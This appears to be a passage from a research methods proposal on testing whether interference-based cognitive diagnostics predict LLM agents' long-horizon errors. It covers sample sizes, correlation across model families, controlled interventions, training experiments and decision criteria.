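The study needs a pilot to choose its task lengths, as the results in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) show. Nine models had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Seven of them always succeeded on chains of two links, and none succeeded on more than a third of the chains of 16. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini both had perfect scores at two and four links, but at eight Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 20%. A diagnostic should predict this sort of difference, and a study that tested only the shortest and longest chains would have missed most of it.

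Researchers should also fit a slope for each model instead of working from averages. Mittal reports an average success rate of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, although 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The projection presumably averages over models and tasks, some of which almost never fail, so an operator can learn little about any particular agent from the average per-step rate.

Each model would do 100 runs, with ten at every length in each of two scaffolds. One scaffold would keep the full history in the context window, and the other would add notes and summarise old messages. Testing both matters because even trained behaviour can depend on the scaffold. In *SKT* (2026), a small Qwen model gained about half as much in one scaffold when trained on runs from another as when trained on runs from the same scaffold.

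This design measures the models' slopes with a consistency of nearly 0.8 if a typical error rate is 10%, errors within a run are weakly related, and the true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2 across models. It requires 15,500 steps per model. At the six cents per tool call implied by *AutoVend*, testing an expensive model would cost about $940, and testing 60 of them would cost less than $60,000.

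### How many models?

Ten models with 1,000 runs each give a sample of ten, because extra runs only make each model's score more precise. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that treating responses from one model as independent observations raises the risk of false positives.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

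n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z is r on Fisher's z scale

| True correlation | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 13 |

By the same formula, a study of ten models can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.79 or more, and a study of 15 only 0.67 or more. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks. Ten may be enough to show whether two benchmarks nearly agree, but it is far too few to detect the moderate correlations expected here. Noise in the scores lowers the observed correlation, so the study would need still more models. Testing three pairings also calls for a stricter significance threshold, which raises the required number of models from 29 to about 38.

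Samples of this size are feasible, since *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* tested 39 models and *CogBattery* tested 54. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) comes closest to the design needed here. Contreras registered the plan in advance, gave models from 17 developers a questionnaire about typical behaviour, and compared their answers with human ratings of their writing. The average correlation over five traits was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. This was a fairly clear negative result, but the interval for a single trait, verbosity, ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

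The same study supports scoring the stockroom with a program rather than a language model. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. A language model used as a judge might share a bias with the models it rates, which would make a diagnostic look valid when it isn't.

### Sixty models can count as thirty

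The numbers above hold only if models are independent, but models from one developer tend to score alike. In *BeyondBench* (2025), model family accounted for 68–78% of the variation in reasoning scores. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) found a typical correlation of 0.81 among related models across six families, although the correlation for one pair was as low as 0.42.

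*GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction for the average of grouped data, which divides the sample size by 1 + ρ(m − 1). Here m is the number of models per family and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between families. For a correlation, the loss depends on how strongly both measures cluster:

equivalent independent models = n / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂(m − 1))

where ρ₁ is the share for the test and ρ₂ the share for the failure. Suppose both are 0.7. Sixty models from 20 families are then worth about 30 independent ones, just enough to detect a correlation of 0.5. Doubling the sample to six models per family raises the equivalent number only to about 35. A new developer is therefore worth much more than another model from a familiar one. The sample should still include several strong models with similar general scores, to check whether the diagnostic can rank them.

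*GYROval* also warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time may give them 8–12% of the time. A study of twenty families would have the same problem, so researchers should compute its intervals by resampling whole families.

Researchers should also test forecasts on models from developers left out of the fitting, as in the bank study. Even then, a large difference in accuracy can be inconclusive if the sample is small. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) registered such a forecast of how the effects of altering a model's internal activations would change in agent work. The forecast's average error was 0.28, compared with 2.96 for a rival method, but the test included only four models and the intervals around the two errors overlapped heavily.

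An easy way to add cases is to use checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Checkpoints of the same model share a design and most of their training data, so nine of them can show whether a test score and a failure rate change together during that model's training, but not whether the relation holds for other models.

Compressed versions are more interesting because compression can alter interference more than overall accuracy. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) stored the weights of three open models in 4 bits each instead of 16. Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 96.5%, but when each attribute had 64 values it fell from 81.0% to 68.3%. The other two models also lost six to eight points at a high load. Researchers could run the original and compressed versions as agents and see whether errors with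 outdated values increase. Each pair would still count as one case, and compression may also damage other abilities. The losses occurred with words such as colours and occupations, while the effect went the other way with numbers, so a stockroom version of this experiment should update suppliers' names as well as stock counts.

### Beating cheaper forecasts

To measure the diagnostic's incremental validity, the study should first forecast each failure from a general benchmark index, the model's release date and five separate 25-step runs of the job. It should then add the diagnostic to the forecast and measure how much the error falls on models from developers left out of the fitting. Of the three original predictors, the short runs will probably be the hardest to improve on.

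Published scores may also predict the diagnostic score itself. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's known benchmark scores and predicted them from the rest. For 35 of 49 benchmarks, the median error was below 15%. If an interference score can be predicted that accurately, an operator could estimate it instead of running the test.

In a partial correlation, controlling for each of the three rivals requires one more model, so detecting a remaining correlation of 0.5 takes about 32 independent models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 88. A study of 60 models from 20 families could therefore detect a large improvement in prediction from a diagnostic, but not a small one.

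### Changing interference inside the job

Even a specific and useful correlation would not show that interference causes the errors. Researchers can test this by varying interference while keeping the length of the job fixed. In one version of a 200-step job, the supplier of the product the agent must order changes 32 times. In the other version, it changes once, and the other 31 updates concern products the agent never orders. Both versions have the same number of records and tokens, as in Guo and colleagues' matched prompts.

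If the extra changes raise the error rate from 5% to 15%, about 140 independent decisions per version are enough to detect the increase in one model. More runs of the same model add evidence here, because the question is whether interference causes errors in that model. Testing whether the diagnostic predicts the size of the increase still requires many models. Error rates should rise more in models with low interference scores, and state-tracking scores should predict the increase less well than interference scores do.

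Researchers could also keep the number of updates fixed and change where one old record appears. Guo and colleagues placed a mention clearly marked as historical either far from the question or near it, using the same messages in both versions. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value 14.8% of the time when the mention was far away and 36.7% when it was near, while GPT-4o never did. In the stockroom, an old delivery note could reappear at step 60 or step 190.

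Simply shortening the history would be a worse test, because it can also remove information the agent needs. Mittal shortened it in tasks such as keeping account balances, and success fell faster with task length than it did with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters and the length of the context doesn't, but the shortened history left out some of the agent's earlier work, which may be why the agent failed.

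*When to Forget* (2026) provides a more precise method. It saves an agent's state, then resumes from it with a block of failed actions kept, summarised or removed, using the same random seeds and leaving the environment unchanged. To test for interference, researchers would replace outdated records with irrelevant ones of the same length. The damage-and-repair edits in the bank study were similar but rarely changed the final score, so the new study should score the next decision an edit affects as well as the job's outcome.

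Researchers can also intervene inside open models. Guo and colleagues redirected attention towards the current value, which corrected most errors where a model gave an old value and preserved nearly all the answers that were already right. The result held across several model families, but they tested direct questions, not agents at work, and a long job may be harder. In the small model Pythia-160M, altering the internal representation of an update corrected 92.8% of failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7% of the same failures when the rest of the conversation came in between.

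### Training a model to resist interference

If training a model to resist interference also reduced its errors as an agent, that would be even stronger evidence. *Learning to Forget* is the nearest attempt. It adds a component called SleepGate, which learns to give less attention to entries that newer ones have replaced. The paper tested this on artificial sequences of updates, using a model with 793,000 parameters, and left agent tasks for later work.

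SleepGate was 97% accurate with ten values per key and 16.5% accurate with 30, while the alternatives never exceeded 18%. But when the key had a single value and there was nothing to forget, SleepGate was 82.5% accurate and an ordinary version of the model was only 8% accurate. The ordinary model had barely learned to look up values, so much of SleepGate's advantage may not come from resisting interference.

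A better experiment would start with six capable open models from different developers and train two copies of each. One copy would practise giving the latest value in streams with many replacements. The other would practise on equally long streams with no replacements, so that both copies get the same amount of practice looking up values. If the first copy made fewer errors with outdated values in all six pairs, a result this consistent would have about a 3% probability of occurring by chance. The agents should also be tested in scaffolds that did not appear in training.

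The training might make goal drift worse, because a model that learns to favour the newest information might follow a colleague's suggestion over the original instruction. It might also accept a later record that was cancelled. Researchers should therefore count both of these failures after training, as well as errors with outdated values. If only the errors with outdated values fell, that would be the clearest sign of a specific cause. A general improvement could just mean that the model had become better at reading long records.

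### The thresholds proposed by Patel and colleagues

Patel and colleagues provide an example of fixing the criteria in advance. They want leaderboards to rank agents by how well their results carry over to new conditions, and propose three tests of this: held-out tasks, new kinds of equipment, and reworded requests. Their claim that ordinary rankings transfer poorly would need four results:

- The rank correlation between the original and new conditions is below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests.
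- The top three agents fall out of the top five in at least 10% of splits between original and held-out tasks.
- Agents with higher average scores tend to vary more across conditions, with a correlation above 0.2.
- The top ten under the proposed ranking and the top ten by average score have an overlap below 0.85, measured as the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on either.

They promise to declare the claim refuted if a controlled experiment doesn't meet these criteria. This commitment is unusual and welcome, but some of the thresholds are too easy to meet. If scores in each experimental condition have a consistency of 0.8, the expected correlation is about 0.8 even if the agents' true ranking doesn't change, which is already below the 0.85 threshold. The first criterion should compare the observed correlation with this ceiling. The overlap criterion is even easier to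 meet, because two top-ten lists that differ by a single agent share nine of 11 names, an overlap of 0.82. Any difference in membership would therefore count in favour of the claim.

In the pilot, Patel and colleagues would compare agents' rankings on the original and held-out tasks. If the correlation between the rankings exceeds 0.95 for all three agent designs, they would scale back their claim. They would run the full study if the correlation is between 0.65 and 0.95, and a smaller one if it is lower. But with 20 agents, an observed correlation of 0.85 has a confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.94, which covers almost the entire range for running the full study. Their power calculation for reworded tasks also uses 1,200 observations, although these come from only ten agents. They had not run the pilot when they published the plan in June 2026, and no results seem to have appeared since.

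The plan also compares agents' results with their results on other agent tasks, so even a successful pilot would not show whether cognitive diagnostics predict long-horizon reliability. A study of diagnostics could still follow the plan in stating which results would count against the claim.

### Which results would decide the matter?

With the equivalent of 30 independent models, an observed correlation above about 0.36 would differ significantly from zero for a single pairing. A lower correlation would not by itself refute the claim, because a small study can easily miss a real relation. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* describes methods for testing whether a correlation lies within limits set in advance. In a simple one-sided version of this test, an observed correlation below about 0.23 would rule out a true correlation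 of 0.5 or more. A result between 0.23 and 0.36 would be inconclusive. If the true correlation is zero, ruling out a correlation of 0.3 or more would take about 68 independent models.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Matched pairs correlate more than unmatched ones, and the tests improve forecasts for new developers beyond all three rivals | Supports using the diagnostics to forecast specific failures |
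| The same, and changing interference changes errors with outdated values | Also supports interference as a cause |
| Matched and unmatched pairs correlate equally | Limits the diagnostics to measuring general ability |
| The link appears only in the scaffold with the full history | Limits the forecast to agents without useful memory |
| Changing interference changes the errors, but the test doesn't predict which models suffer most | Supports the cause but not the test |
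| Matched correlations are low enough to rule out 0.5, with consistent measures on both sides | Refutes a strong link |
| Training improves the interference score but clearly doesn't reduce errors with outdated values, even with the full history | Counts heavily against the test measuring a cause of those errors |

Researchers could first run the experiment that varies interference inside the job, since it needs only a handful of models. If 32 changes of supplier cause no more errors than one, even in models that do badly on the interference test, there is little reason to run 60 models to find out whether that test predicts those errors.
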